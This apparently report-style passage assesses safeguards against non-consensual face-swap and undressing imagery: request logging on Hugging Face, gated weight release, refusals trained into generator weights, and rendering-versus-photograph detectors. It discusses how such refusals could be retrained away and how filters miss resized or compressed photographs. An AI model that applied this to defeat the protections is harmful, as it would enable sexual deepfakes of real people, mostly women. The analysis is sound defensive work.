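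To see what people ask for, Bouchaud and Semenzin put up image-editing Spaces that recorded requests and returned only an error message. In one week, they collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. They used an AI model to classify the requests and checked part of its work by hand. The model classified 73% of the requests as sexual. Of those, 83% asked to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture, and 95% of these people were women. Minors were the target in 6.7% of the sexual requests. Only 3.6% of all requests involved recognisable public figures, so a filter with a list of celebrities would have missed nearly all the requests.

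Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a lower bound for such Spaces, because they did not advertise theirs for sexual content. It is hard to be sure of that. They deliberately recorded nothing that could identify users, so a few persistent visitors may account for many of the requests. People turned away by stricter services may also gather on a platform with few filters. The figure reflects demand at free, unfiltered image editors and is weak evidence of how people use image editing in general.

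Two days after the report came out, Senator Margaret Hassan wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive. According to her letter (US Congress Joint Economic Committee, 2026), the company had acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers adopt, but had reportedly said that it was not technically able to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. This is plausible, since each Space runs whatever code its author wrote.

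In response, Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026) suggested in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* that the platform could test the Spaces themselves instead of filtering every visitor's request. A program would send each Space a test portrait with a request to undress the person, then check whether the result is sexual and still shows the same face. The face check matters because sexual images of invented people may be legitimate. Of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces at the time, 83% used a software framework that other programs can operate automatically. A prototype found several Spaces that could undress an arbitrary person.

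Bouchaud and Faddoul concede that some Spaces cannot be reached this way and that the similarity threshold is arbitrary. Their test also does not cover sexual images of celebrities made without an uploaded portrait. For a face-swap Space, the tester would have to supply two pictures and compare the result with the source face. Such testing would not stop individual requests, but it would let the platform identify which Spaces to shut down or send back to their authors for a filter. Hugging Face can take these steps with Spaces on its own servers, but not with weights that somebody has already downloaded.

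### ALADDIN and gated release

A developer can also give out weights only on request, an approach called gated release. The plugin that Girbig and colleagues suggested, with its identity check before the download, was a version of this. A recent example is ALADDIN, a face-swap model that Shchekotov, Gritsaev and colleagues released in October 2026 with the paper *Adversarial Latent Diffusion Distillation for One-Step Identity Swapping*. The researchers work at Constructor University in Bremen and at Sumsub, an identity-verification company.

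Diffusion models usually need many steps to make a picture. ALADDIN needs one. It treats the target image *x*ₜ as a slightly noisy version of the finished swap, and computes the swap as

*x̂* = *x*ₜ − *σ* · *v*(*x*ₜ, *σ*, *x*ₛ),

where *x*ₛ is the source face, *σ* = 0.2 is the assumed noise level and *v* is the network's estimate of what to take away. The network works on a compressed form of the images. In training, it is penalised when the identity embedding of the result differs from that of the source face, when the pose, expression or background changes, and when a second network can tell the result from a real photograph.

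Shchekotov and colleagues acknowledge that a faster method makes large-scale abuse easier. They published their code and a detector that recognises ALADDIN's images, but they warn that it is not a general deepfake detector. They share the weights only for research, by application, under terms that forbid impersonation, fraud and non-consensual content.

Requiring approval for access to the weights creates a record of who received them and keeps them away from casual users, but it provides no way to retrieve a copy that an approved researcher passes on. If that happened, a website could use the published detector to find pictures made with the leaked model.

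Independent retraining may be a bigger weakness than leaks. ALADDIN builds on FLUX, a publicly available image generator, and on photograph collections that other face-swap researchers already use. Training the first version took about four and a half hours on four H100 processors, or 18 processor-hours. A refined version needed only 15,000 further training samples, compared with 100,000 for the first. Somebody with the published code and enough skill could probably train a similar model without applying to anyone or agreeing to the terms. They would still have work to do, including preparing 4.1 million training images, but the code would let them skip the experiments that went into finding the method, which the reported hours do not include.

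Shchekotov and colleagues justify releasing anything at all on defensive grounds. Companies that verify identities need realistic swaps to train and test their detectors, and if attackers already have convincing tools, defenders need examples that are at least as good. This is a stronger argument for giving the weights to researchers than for publishing them for everyone, and Shchekotov and colleagues seem to agree, since they gated the release. For some purposes, a developer could keep the weights private and share a large set of finished swaps instead.

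They also point out that public tools already produce convincing swaps, and their measurements support this. APPLE, an earlier diffusion model with a public release, matches one version of ALADDIN in how well it transfers identity and comes close in realism. An abuser who wants a single picture would therefore gain very little from ALADDIN. The main difference is speed, since a swap on an H100 takes 0.29 seconds with ALADDIN and 5.80 seconds with APPLE, or roughly 12,400 swaps an hour instead of 620. Any extra harm from the release would come mostly from people who want swaps in bulk.

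A tool can also be public without abusers using it. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), a small number of models produce a disproportionate share of the sexual AI video online, and people get variants of these models largely from a few websites. If that is right, developers' decisions about which models to release and popular websites' decisions about which to host matter a good deal, even when comparable software is available elsewhere.

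The same holds for the small add-on files that teach an image generator to draw a particular person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) studied such models on the platforms Hugging Face and Civitai. According to Fraunhofer AISEC's summary of the paper, 96% of the deepfake models targeted women, many were apparently meant for intimate imagery in breach of the platforms' rules, and making one takes little time or computing power. A host can delete these files and make them harder to find, but anyone who kept a copy can upload it elsewhere.

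The model takes 18 processor-hours to train, so publishing the code and restricting the weights limits access only until one capable person trains a copy and posts it. The same restriction would be more effective for a model that took months to train on a large cluster, because most people would be unable to rebuild it.

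## Secure Swap: a refusal built into the model's weights

A developer who releases a face-swap model can't force users to keep a separate filter, but can train the model itself to refuse certain faces. *Robust Secure Swap* (Dai, Fei and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, Secure Swap, that trains the generator to redact the face of anyone on a list of protected people, called persons of interest. For everyone else, the generator makes the swap and adds an invisible watermark that identifies the model that produced the image.

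### The ID Passport layer

The component that separates the two cases is a part of the generator called the ID Passport layer.

Three of the four researchers had already built a similar refusal into models that edit faces. *IDGuard* (Dai, Fei and Huang, 2024) inserts an "ID Normalization Layer" into an existing editing model. One network extracts the identity of the face in the input image, and another turns the identities of listed people into parameters for the new layer. A normalisation layer typically rescales the feature maps inside a model, as in SimSwap. If the rescaling depends on who is in the picture, the same model can edit one face normally and fail on another.

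*IDGuard* reports 100% protection even when the photograph of a listed person was not in the training set. The refusal therefore depends on the person's identity rather than on particular photographs. The developer can also add people later without retraining the model.

A face-swap model receives two faces, unlike an editing model, which receives one, so the developer has to decide which face the list applies to. Checking the source face protects a politician from having their face put into a pornographic video. Checking the target image would stop someone from replacing the politician's face in genuine footage, which is usually less harmful.

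A generator like this has to learn three tasks at the same time. The general form of such a training objective (a sketch, not the formula from Secure Swap) is

*L* = *L*_swap + *a* · *L*_refuse + *b* · *L*_mark.

Training minimizes the total, *L*. *L*_swap measures how poor the swaps of unlisted people are, *L*_refuse measures how much of a listed person's face still gets through, and *L*_mark measures how often a decoder misreads the watermark. The developer chooses the weights *a* and *b*. A large *a* makes the refusal more reliable but may lower the quality of ordinary swaps.

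### What the watermark can trace

Dai and colleagues train a watermark encoder and decoder together with the generator. Both can be detached from it, so a developer could presumably keep the decoder for investigations and give users only the generator.

The decoder extracted the watermark with over 99% accuracy. If that figure counts individual bits, as is common in watermarking research, a 32-bit mark read at 99% accuracy would be entirely correct only about 72% of the time. A single wrong bit would still seldom lead an investigator to the wrong model, because two random 32-bit marks differ in 16 places on average.

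Dai and colleagues could also tell the marks of different protected models apart, which could help trace a picture, but only after it has been made. A hosted service that keeps logs could look for the customer who requested the picture. For a downloaded copy of the model, the mark could at best help identify the person who first received that copy, as with the model fingerprints discussed for the animation plugin.

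A watermark can also go into a genuine photograph before anyone has altered it. *Towards Generalized Proactive Defense against Face Swapping with Contour-Hybrid Watermark* (2025) hides a message about the person's identity in the region around the contour of the face. After a swap, the message still describes the original face, so a platform can detect that the visible face no longer matches it. This protects the target image, but it would do little for a victim whose photo served as the source face, because the swap carries over the victim's identity without the pixels around the face.

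### Interpreting the 100% protection rate

Dai and colleagues report that Secure Swap protected listed people in 100% of tests and preserved the ordinary face-swap function. A filter that passes *n* independent tests without an error could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. For 3,000 tests, for example, that is one failure in 1,000. A protection rate also counts only false negatives, so a second figure is needed to show how many unlisted people the model refuses.

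Dai and colleagues tested their protected models against attacks on the images and attacks on the model, for both online and offline use, and found them robust. An online user can change only the images, for instance by compressing or resizing them. Someone with an offline copy, called a man-at-the-end attacker, can also change the model's weights.

Many users round a model's weights to save memory. A refusal that survives this mild change may not survive retraining designed to remove it, which is much more severe. The reported robustness is good evidence that the protection withstands normal handling and some deliberate tampering. It is weaker evidence that the protection would withstand an attacker who has the weights, photographs of a listed person and time to keep trying.

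The researchers' plain-language summary of *Robust Secure Swap* leaves making the method work with the latest image generators to future work.

### Removing one person from a diffusion model

In *PIU*, Cancino Estrada, Díaz Lupone and colleagues (2026) describe the drawbacks of a trained-in refusal in more detail. They removed individual people from Arc2Face, a diffusion model that generates a face from an identity embedding. Arc2Face is not a face-swap model, since it has no target image, but it receives identities in the same form as most face-swap models.

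Their method does not produce a blank image. When the model receives the embedding of the person it should forget, it learns to draw someone else, called the anchor. To see how, recall that a diffusion model removes noise step by step. Let *ε*(*c*) be the noise that the model in training predicts for identity *c*, and *ε**(*c*) the prediction of the unchanged original. Both also depend on the noisy image and the current step, which the formulas here leave out. With *c*_f for the person to forget and *c*_a for the anchor, the prediction the model should learn is

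*y* = *ε**(*c*_a) − *η*[*ε**(*c*_f) − *ε**(*c*_a)].

If *η* is 0, the model simply learns to draw the anchor. A larger *η* also pushes it away from the person to forget. The first part of the training loss measures how far the model still is from this goal:

*L*_forget = average of ‖*ε*(*c*_f) − *y*‖².

The second part keeps the model's predictions for other people, *c*_r, the same as before:

*L*_preserve = average of ‖*ε*(*c*_r) − *ε**(*c*_r)‖².

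The total is *L*_forget + *λ* · *L*_preserve, and the researchers set *λ* to 10.

The researchers tested the method on 50 people, starting each time from the original model. They measured success by comparing the embeddings of generated faces with the person's average embedding. For the person the model was meant to forget, this similarity fell from 0.78 to 0.31. For other people, it fell only from 0.75 to 0.72, and a score for the quality of their face images from 0.76 to 0.75. So the side effects can be small, at least when the model has to forget only one person.

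Smaller tests on ten people show that this result depends on balancing the removal of one person's face against the preservation of others. With *η* at 0, training the model to draw somebody else was not enough. The similarity for the person to forget was still 0.56, and the pictures kept recognisable traits. When the researchers instead left out *L*_preserve, the similarity for other people dropped to 0.23, and their faces drifted towards the anchor. Retraining all 900 million weights also damaged other people's faces. The best results came from changing only 37 million weights, about 4% of the model, in the layers that respond most to identity.

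Cancino Estrada and colleagues use as the anchor the average embedding of another person from a collection of celebrity photographs. This would be a problem for a face-swap service. If someone tried to put a protected person's face on a nude picture, a generator trained this way might make the picture resemble a different real person. An invented face would be a better anchor, and Secure Swap's redaction avoids the problem altogether.

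### Who gets onto the list

A list protects only the people on it. *IDGuard* gives national leaders as an example of whom to include, and Secure Swap is also meant to protect celebrities. Such people are frequent targets of political fakes, but few of the image-editing requests that AI Forensics collected on Hugging Face involved them. If classmates misused a pupil's school photo, Secure Swap would watermark the output but would not refuse the swap.

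A developer could open the list to everyone, but enrolment requires face data. Cancino Estrada and colleagues had an average of 15 pictures per person and used about two thirds of them for training. A method like IDGuard avoids retraining for each new person but still needs data on that person's face. People who fear image abuse would have to give their photographs to the kind of company they worry about. The company would also have to check that applicants are enrolling their own faces, because otherwise anyone could block another person's legitimate swaps.

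Being on the list of protected people can itself be sensitive, because anyone with access to the model can submit a photograph and see whether it refuses. That hardly matters for a president, but if someone enrolled after threats from an ex-partner, the ex-partner could learn from a refusal that the person had taken precautions. Keeping the list secret would not help much, just as researchers were able to recover the hidden concepts behind Stable Diffusion's safety filter.

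False matches with look-alikes become more likely as the list grows. Suppose a recognition network wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 100,000, an excellent rate for a single comparison. If the comparisons were independent, an ordinary user would still have almost a 10% chance of matching somebody on a list of 10,000 people. The chance would be higher for twins and close relatives of people on the list.

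PIU grouped celebrity photographs by the similarity of their embeddings and treated each group as one person. Two groups sometimes showed the same person even though their average embeddings had a cosine similarity of only 0.4 or 0.5. This suggests that a strict similarity threshold would miss some pictures of a listed person.

The method also trains the model to forget mixtures of the person's embeddings, so the refusal covers a small region around the known pictures. This should help the model refuse new photographs of the same person, but it would presumably also refuse a look-alike whose embedding falls inside the region.

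Each of the 50 experiments removed just one person, so they don't show how well this approach would handle a long list. Cancino Estrada and colleagues leave removing several people in sequence to future work. If each removal slightly reduced accuracy on other people's faces, the losses might add up over a list of thousands. IDGuard can protect several people at once, so it is the more natural starting point for a long list.

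If the list is stored as data so that the developer can add people without retraining, a user who runs the model on their own computer may be able to change the list too. Fixing the list in the weights prevents this but makes updates slow. Neither kind of update reaches an offline copy unless its user installs it, so a person who enrols today has no protection from copies downloaded yesterday and not updated since.

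### Whether a refusal survives further training

People who download open image models often train them further, for example to teach them a drawing style. Most do this for harmless reasons and may not care about the refusal, but the training might still remove it.

*SPQR* (2025) is a benchmark that tests whether safety training in image models holds up under benign further training. It cites *Unstable Unlearning* by Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, which warns of "concept resurgence" in diffusion models, the return of something a model had unlearned. If ordinary training can bring back what a developer removed, deliberate retraining should be at least as effective.

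Some refusals are weak even before anyone retrains the model. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) reports that models trained to forget unsafe concepts remain vulnerable to both fixed and adaptive attacks, and produce worse images of harmless subjects. It attributes these problems partly to earlier methods identifying the neurons responsible for a concept only once, although the relevant neurons change during training. It proposes locating them again at every step, which makes the unlearning more robust to both kinds of attack. But a refusal that depends on particular neurons could also become outdated when a user trains the model further.

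These studies concern text-to-image models, and their results may not carry over exactly to face swapping. A refusal may be easier to remove from a face-swap generator. A text-to-image model can reproduce a person's likeness only if it was trained on pictures of them, so in principle a developer can remove what it learned. A face-swap generator receives the identity from outside, as an embedding, each time it runs, and works for people who weren't in its training data. The refusal is an exception to this general ability, so someone who retrains the model only has to remove the exception, not teach the model what the listed person looks like.

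Removing the refusal by retraining would probably not take much computing. In PIU, adding it took 400 training steps and changed about 4% of the weights. Removal could take more, but probably not far more. For Arc2Face, retraining is unnecessary because the original model is public, and a trained-in refusal can only restrict people who have no access to an equally good version without it.

A refusal built into the weights is still an improvement over a filter that users can switch off. *HOSE* (2026), which proposes another way of removing concepts from image models, argues that changes inside a model are more reliable than external filtering alone. People who can use the model only through an interface can't get past either safeguard, provided it works. Putting the refusal in the weights makes the most difference for users who would delete a line of code but don't know how to retrain a network,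 at least until somebody shares a retrained copy.

### Refusing every real person

The 2022 proposal for an animation tool included a broader refusal, in which the generator returns an invalid output for any real human. No one would have to enrol, and the company would not need to store face data for a list. School pupils would have the same protection as presidents, and it would make no difference if one person looked like another.

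Such a rule makes sense only if the product has no legitimate use for real people's faces in that role. An animation tool could apply the rule to the character image. In an ordinary face-swap app, customers want to insert their own or their friends' faces, so the rule would block nearly everything. A list is more practical there, despite its gaps.

To train the broader refusal, a developer would need two large sets of examples. The first would contain photographs of real people, each paired with a black image as the correct output. It would have to cover all ages and skin tones, make-up, poor lighting and old cameras, because any group left out might go unprotected. The second would contain renderings, from simple cartoons to highly realistic digital humans, each paired with a correctly animated version. The realistic renderings would matter most, because the model would learn from them how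 to distinguish a rendering from a photograph of a real person.

The generator makes a picture *G*(*x*, *d*) from a character image *x* and an actor's performance *d*. If *B* is the black image, the loss could be ‖*G*(*x*, *d*) − *B*‖² when *x* is a photograph and the usual animation loss when *x* is a rendering. A developer would then have to measure both kinds of error on people and characters the model had not seen in training.

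This is probably harder than refusing the people on a list. In each PIU experiment, the model had to forget one person and keep thousands of others. Here it would have to refuse all real people while still working for renderings, which also have eyes, mouths and skin. *HOSE* says that harmful and harmless concepts partly share the same internal representations, so removing one can disturb the other. A photograph of a face and a realistic rendering must share most of their representations. The developer might end up with a model that refuses real people and animates realistic characters badly.

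Another option is to leave real people out of the training pictures, so that the generator never learns to draw them. For text-to-image models, *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) notes that retraining from scratch on filtered data is expensive and that unsafe concepts often remain anyway. An animation generator is a narrower case, and a studio can render as many training faces as it needs. The generator's encoder must still be trained on real people to capture the actor's expressions, but its decoder could learn from renderings alone. Given a photograph of a person, the generator might then draw something closer to a cartoon, or it might still copy the person fairly well, especially if the training set included very realistic renderings.

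Someone with the weights could also retrain this generator, but they would have to teach it to draw photographic faces, which is more work than removing an exception for a few listed names.

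## Telling rendered faces from photographs

A generator trained to refuse every real person has to work out whether a face comes from a camera or from graphics software, and so does the separate filter that Girbig and colleagues wanted for their animation tool. Researchers in image forensics have studied this problem since at least 2003, usually to expose renderings passed off as photographs. They now report accuracies close to 100%, but mostly on images from the same collections they used for training.

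The filter in an animation tool instead looks for photographs. A false negative is a photograph it lets through, and a false positive is a rendering it blocks.

### Traces of cameras and renderers

In a digital camera, light passes through a lens and then a mosaic of coloured filters, so each point on the sensor records only one colour. Software estimates the missing colours from neighbouring points, a step called demosaicing, then corrects the colours and compresses the file. The hardware and the software both leave traces in the picture, as *Joint Learning of Deep Texture and High-Frequency Features for Computer-Generated Image Detection* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2022) explains.

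Sensor noise is the best-known hardware trace. To measure it, a program removes the noise from a photograph *I*ᵢ and subtracts the cleaned version *D*(*I*ᵢ) from the original. Averaging the remainders over *n* photographs from the same camera gives

*P* = (1/*n*) Σ (*I*ᵢ − *D*(*I*ᵢ)).

Random noise and leftover scene content mostly cancel out in the average, and the sensor's fixed pattern remains.

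A renderer starts from the geometry of a scene, works out which surfaces are visible, calculates how light falls on them and adds textures. Because it has no sensor or colour mosaic, its output should lack camera noise, although artists sometimes add grain to make a rendering look like film.

Ordinary handling, such as resizing, can destroy the traces a camera leaves in a photograph. *Distinguishing Computer Graphics from Natural Images Using Convolution Neural Networks* (Rahmouni, Nozick and colleagues, 2018) points out that a test for demosaicing works only at an image's original resolution, because scaling alters the pattern that demosaicing leaves. Face-swap pipelines usually scale the face when they align it, so a filter that relies on this pattern has to run on the upload before that step. The filter may still fail if a messaging app resized the picture before the user uploaded it.

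Other methods measure texture and colour. Rendered surfaces can look too smooth, partly because they consist of flat triangles. But in an example that Xu and colleagues analyse, the rendering's texture is rougher and more irregular than the photograph's, so a rule based only on smoothness would sometimes misclassify images.

Most recent detectors leave the choice of cues to a neural network. The network slides small grids of numbers, called filters, over the image, and training adjusts the numbers until the results separate rendered images from photographs. Some of the grids that Rahmouni and colleagues obtained calculated the difference between neighbouring pixels, much like older hand-made methods. Others were combinations a person would have been unlikely to think of. Fine detail seems to matter most. When Xu and colleagues removed the step in their detector that isolates it, accuracy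 fell from 97.4% to 91.8%.

*Assessing and Improving the Identification of Computer-Generated Portraits* (Holmes, Banks and Farid, 2016) mentions methods that tell rendered faces from photographs by measuring a face's asymmetry, the repetition in its expressions, and the flow of blood under the skin. Repeated expressions and blood flow show up only in video, so they would not help a filter that receives a single picture of a neutral character.

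### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar collections

Rahmouni and colleagues compared 1,800 screenshots from five photorealistic video games with 1,800 photographs. Their network divides an image into tiles of 100 by 100 pixels and estimates for each tile *i* the probability *r*ᵢ that it comes from a rendering. It then adds up the evidence from all the tiles:

*S* = Σ log(*r*ᵢ / (1 − *r*ᵢ)).

If *S* is positive, the program classifies the whole image as a rendering. Many weak judgements can add up to a strong one. Ten tiles with a probability of 0.6 each would give odds of about 58 to 1 if they were independent. The network was right for 84.8% of single tiles and 93.2% of whole images.

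Soon afterwards, *Modular Convolutional Neural Network for Discriminating between Computer-Generated Images and Photographic Images* (Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues, 2018) reported up to 100% accuracy on the same collection. Its detector reused the early layers of an existing network trained to recognise objects. When the researchers shrank the test images to 360p, a common size for low-quality online video, accuracy fell to about 52%, hardly better than guessing. After they retrained the detector on a mixture of sizes, its accuracy was up to 97.9% on the small images and 98.9% on the large ones.

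The retraining shows that small images still contain usable differences. Before that, the detector's collapse showed that a perfect score is possible even when a detector works only on a narrow range of images. The collection may have made the task too easy. Its photographs were much larger than the screenshots and all came from a set taken with a few Nikon models, so a network could do well partly by learning what those cameras' files look like.

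Xu and colleagues trained their detector on about 4,100 renderings, many of them game screenshots, and as many photographs. It was 97.4% accurate on other images from the same collection but 87.6% accurate on pictures that a different team had gathered from the internet. In this second collection, it recognised 88% of the photographs and 87% of the renderings. A filter that used it to block photographs would have let through about one in eight and blocked a similar share of the renderings. Five older methods were between 58% and 81% accurate on the second collection. The method by Rahmouni and colleagues scored lowest, though it had been 88.5% accurate on the first collection.

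Compression also reduced the accuracy of the detector by Xu and colleagues. On the detector's own image collection, accuracy dropped to 93.3% at a JPEG quality setting of 95, which most people would not notice, and to 87.6% at a setting of 75.

In a more recent study, *Swin Transformer for Robust CGI Images Detection*, Mehta, Sagar and Kumari (2025) used a newer type of network that relates distant parts of an image to each other. They report accuracies of 98%, 97% and 95% on three collections. They also report 98% in what they call inter-dataset testing, but they pooled the three collections for both training and testing, so the network had seen examples from every source. An older network, ResNet-50, also reached 98% on the pool.

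Two of the three collections are also weak evidence about renderings. One, CiFAKE, contains AI-generated pictures rather than renderings. Another, from Columbia University, had lost most of its files to dead links, leaving 43 renderings and 150 photographs. The network found only 67% of the class it was looking for there, presumably the renderings. The remaining collection, with images from 3D modelling tools, is the most relevant, but the 97% result on it does not show how well the network would do on images from unfamiliar software.

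### Four rendering programs

In *Learn with Diversity and from Harder Samples* (2020), Quan and colleagues measured how detectors perform on unfamiliar software by training them on pictures from one rendering program and testing them on pictures from three others.

The researchers downloaded about 1,600 highly realistic images from each of the Artlantis, Autodesk, Corona and VRay online galleries, and set aside 360 per program for testing. The photographs were more varied than in the earlier studies. They came from a collection of high-resolution camera images and from 35 mobile devices, and some had passed through Facebook or WhatsApp. The researchers also randomly resized and compressed the high-resolution photographs to imitate everyday use.

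The researchers compared three networks, and their own was the most accurate. It has two branches that process the image in parallel. One begins with 30 fixed filters, taken from research on hidden messages in images, that bring out faint irregularities between neighbouring pixels. The other learns its first filters from the training images. The researchers intended the different starting points to lead the network to use a wider range of cues.

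The experiment reports the half total error rate,

*E* = (*m* + *b*)/2,

where *m* is the share of photographs that the detector takes for renderings and *b* is the share of renderings that it takes for photographs. In an animation tool, *m* would be the share of photographs missed and *b* the share of renderings blocked.

The table gives *E* in per cent for the two-branch network. Each cell lists the result after normal training, then the result after an additional round.

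| Trained on | Tested on Artlantis | Tested on Autodesk | Tested on Corona | Tested on VRay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artlantis | 1.31 → 2.75 | 10.06 → 4.31 | 14.58 → 7.28 | 11.86 → 5.50 |
| Autodesk | 10.39 → 5.58 | 1.56 → 2.39 | 7.67 → 4.86 | 13.39 → 8.22 |
| Corona | 16.08 → 6.39 | 7.92 → 7.03 | 1.50 → 2.14 | 7.78 → 4.39 |
| VRay | 11.58 → 5.39 | 9.97 → 6.08 | 4.53 → 3.17 | 1.25 → 1.72 |

With normal training, the network's average error was 1.4% on images from the rendering program it was trained on and 10.5% on images from the others. The other two networks usually did worse. The highest error rate, 28.14%, came from an older network trained on Autodesk images and tested on Artlantis images. Quan and colleagues suspect that each program leaves its own subtle traces, for instance in colours and in how light interacts with materials.

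Averaging the two kinds of error hides whether a filter would mostly miss photographs or reject legitimate renderings. The test photographs came from the same pool whichever program was under test, so the share of missed photographs (*m*) should have stayed about the same. For the network trained on Artlantis, *m* can't have been much above 2.6%, or the error on Artlantis itself would have been higher than 1.31%. On Corona, *m* and the share of renderings mistaken for photographs (*b*) must add up to 29.2%, so *b* was probably between 26% and 30%. A filter like this would still catch nearly every photograph, but it would reject more than a quarter of the legitimate renderings from a program it wasn't trained on.

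The additional training was meant to reduce this problem without any pictures from the other programs. Quan and colleagues took renderings from the training set and changed them slightly until the network was almost ready to call them photographs. Each step changes a small, random selection of pixels by one brightness level out of 256:

*x*ₖ₊₁ = *x*ₖ − *β* · *M* · sign(∇*J*(*x*ₖ)).

Here *J* measures how far the network's output is from classifying the image as a photograph, and its gradient ∇*J* gives the direction in which to adjust each pixel. *M* is 1 for the selected pixels and 0 for the rest, and *β* is the size of one brightness level. The process stops when the network assigns a 30% to 50% probability that the image is a photograph. In four examples, no pixel had changed by more than four levels, and the images looked almost the same as the originals. The researchers added the altered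 images to the training set, still labelled as renderings, and repeated the procedure for up to 20 rounds.

The average error on unfamiliar programs fell to 5.7%, while the error on the familiar one rose to 2.3%. Part of this gain came from accepting more mistakes on photographs. Quan and colleagues considered versions of the network that misjudged less than 4% of a separate set of photographs, and deliberately kept the one that misjudged the most photographs. This choice suits a forensic laboratory looking for renderings, but in an animation tool the extra mistakes would let photographs of real people through.

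The gallery pictures were also largely scenes, not faces, so the exact figures may not apply to portraits, because skin and hair pose different problems for a renderer than walls and furniture do. The general problem probably remains, since animators also use many programs and update them often. Developers whose tool accepted characters from only one renderer could train its filter on that renderer's output and avoid most of the difficulty.

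### How well people do

A developer might have people check the doubtful cases. Holmes and colleagues tested how well people can tell computer-generated portraits from photographs. They matched each of 30 computer-generated faces, rendered between 2013 and 2015, with a photograph of a person of similar age, sex, race and pose. They also evened out brightness and colour so that viewers could not use either to tell the pictures apart. Then 250 people recruited online judged all 60 pictures.

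The researchers describe the results with two numbers from signal detection theory. Sensitivity is

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *H* is the share of renderings that viewers recognised, *F* is the share of photographs they mistook for renderings, and *z* converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution. Someone who guesses has a *d*′ of 0. The second number, *β*, measures bias, and a value above 1 means that the viewer tends to answer "photograph".

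For the largest pictures, *d*′ was 1.68 and *β* was 2.60. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, that corresponds to recognising roughly 92% of photographs but only 61% of renderings. If these viewers acted as a filter, they would catch most photographs but wrongly block about two in five renderings. In an earlier test with faces rendered before 2010, *d*′ was 2.46 and the bias was similar, which corresponds to recognising about 94% of photographs and 81% of renderings. Better graphics had made renderings much harder to recognise within a few years.

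When another 250 people first looked at 20 labelled examples, most of the bias disappeared, and they correctly identified about 80% of both kinds of picture. Holmes and colleagues regard this accuracy as a lower bound, since participants earned the same 50 cents however well they did and usually decided within five seconds.

Shrinking the portraits from 600 to 100 pixels lowered people's *d*′ only from 1.68 to 1.45, whereas the network by Nguyen and colleagues had dropped to chance on smaller images. People probably look at the eyes, skin and shape of a face, which shrinking preserves better than pixel noise. A human reviewer could therefore catch some errors that a network makes on resized pictures.

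These results are now mainly of historical interest. Holmes and colleagues expected people to be able to tell rendered faces from photographs for only a few more years, and today's digital humans are more realistic than the portraits in their test.

### When photographs are rare

Most people who upload a character to an animation tool presumably have a legitimate one. Suppose the filter checks 10,000 uploads, of which 1% are photographs of real people, and that it catches 95% of the photographs and wrongly blocks 5% of the renderings. Those rates are better than those of the detector by Xu and colleagues on an unfamiliar collection.

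The filter then catches 95 of the 100 photographs and misses 5. It also blocks 495 of the 9,900 renderings. Of the 590 blocked images, only about 16% are photographs. In general, if *p* is the share of photographs among all uploads, *c* the share of photographs caught and *b* the share of renderings blocked, the share of photographs among blocked images is

*cp* / (*cp* + *b*(1 − *p*)).

This result depends heavily on *p*. If 10% of uploads were photographs, about 68% of the images the same filter blocked would be photographs. If 1% were, the developer would have to reduce *b* to just under 1% for half of the blocked images to be photographs. Renderings from software the filter wasn't trained on raise *b*. If the filter blocked 27% of renderings, as the network trained on Artlantis probably did with Corona's, and photographs were still 1% of uploads, there would be 2,673 false alarms and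 only about 3% of the blocked images would be photographs.

Human review can reduce false alarms but also let more photographs through. Suppose reviewers who are right 80% of the time check the 590 blocked images. They would release 396 of the 495 renderings, leaving 99 wrongly blocked. They would also release 19 of the 95 photographs, raising the number of missed photographs from 5 to 24. This calculation assumes that people and networks make unrelated mistakes. If the most realistic renderings fool both, reviewers would release fewer renderings.

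Some users would also see more errors than others. A studio with a cartoon fox might never be blocked, while one with a highly realistic human character could have the same face blocked every time it uploads a new version. The developer could let that studio prove once that the character is rendered, perhaps by submitting the 3D model, and then approve it permanently.

Missed photographs also cluster around certain users. At a miss rate of 5%, someone with 20 photographs of the same person could expect one to get through unaltered, and deliberate evasion would presumably raise the rate. Counting how often each account is blocked would help, since an animator with one character has little reason to upload 20 different faces.

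### AI-generated images as a third category

Detectors of AI-generated images are easy to find, but they can't tell rendered faces from photographs. They separate the output of generative models from all other images, so pictures from a renderer and pictures from a camera end up in the same group.

Zhong, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised AI-Generated Image Detection*, tested their detector on 1,000 cartoons that people had drawn by hand or with a computer. It classified 98.7% of them as not AI-generated, and two rival detectors did the same for 99.5% and 97.4%. These classifications are correct, but they put the cartoons in the same category as photographs, which makes the detector useless for an animation tool that must accept one and block the other. Blocking images classified as AI-generated would let photographs through, and blocking all other images would also block nearly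 all the cartoons. The percentages might differ for photorealistic renderings, but the detector would still have no separate category for them.

Detectors built for rendered images also work poorly on AI-generated ones. When Xu and colleagues gave AI-generated images to their rendering detector, it classified 40% of them as photographs. Its overall accuracy in that test was 67%, and rose to 97% only after they trained it on such images. According to the survey *Fully AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025), a detector trained on images from one family of AI generators often fails on those from another, much as the detectors Quan and colleagues tested failed on unfamiliar renderers.

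Newer classifications with finer categories can still leave out renderings. *Beyond Real or Fake* (2026) sorts pictures into camera images, fully synthetic images, photographs that AI has altered in places, and photographs that AI has retouched. Its examples of fully synthetic images all come from text-to-image models, so it is unclear where a face rendered in a 3D program belongs.

Part of Zhong and colleagues' work may still be useful. They first trained a network only on photographs to predict camera settings such as focal length, aperture and whether the flash had fired. To do this well, the network had to learn how cameras affect pixels. A statistical model then described the range of values that photographs produce, and the program flagged any image outside that range. They set the threshold so that the program flagged about 2% of the training photographs.

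An animation tool could do the reverse and block every image that falls inside the range. Such a filter would need no examples of renderings, so a new graphics program would not automatically make it fail. Zhong and colleagues did not test it on photorealistic renderings. Camera traces are also fragile. A second version of their detector, also trained on AI images, was right 94.3% of the time on clean pictures but only 78.5% after mild JPEG compression and 76.7% after slight blurring.

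The developer also needs a rule for AI-generated characters. An animator may have used an image generator to create an imaginary hero, which is harmless, but an AI-generated portrait can also show a real person, as in a face swap. Accepting only renderings would be stricter, but it would exclude artists who design characters with AI.

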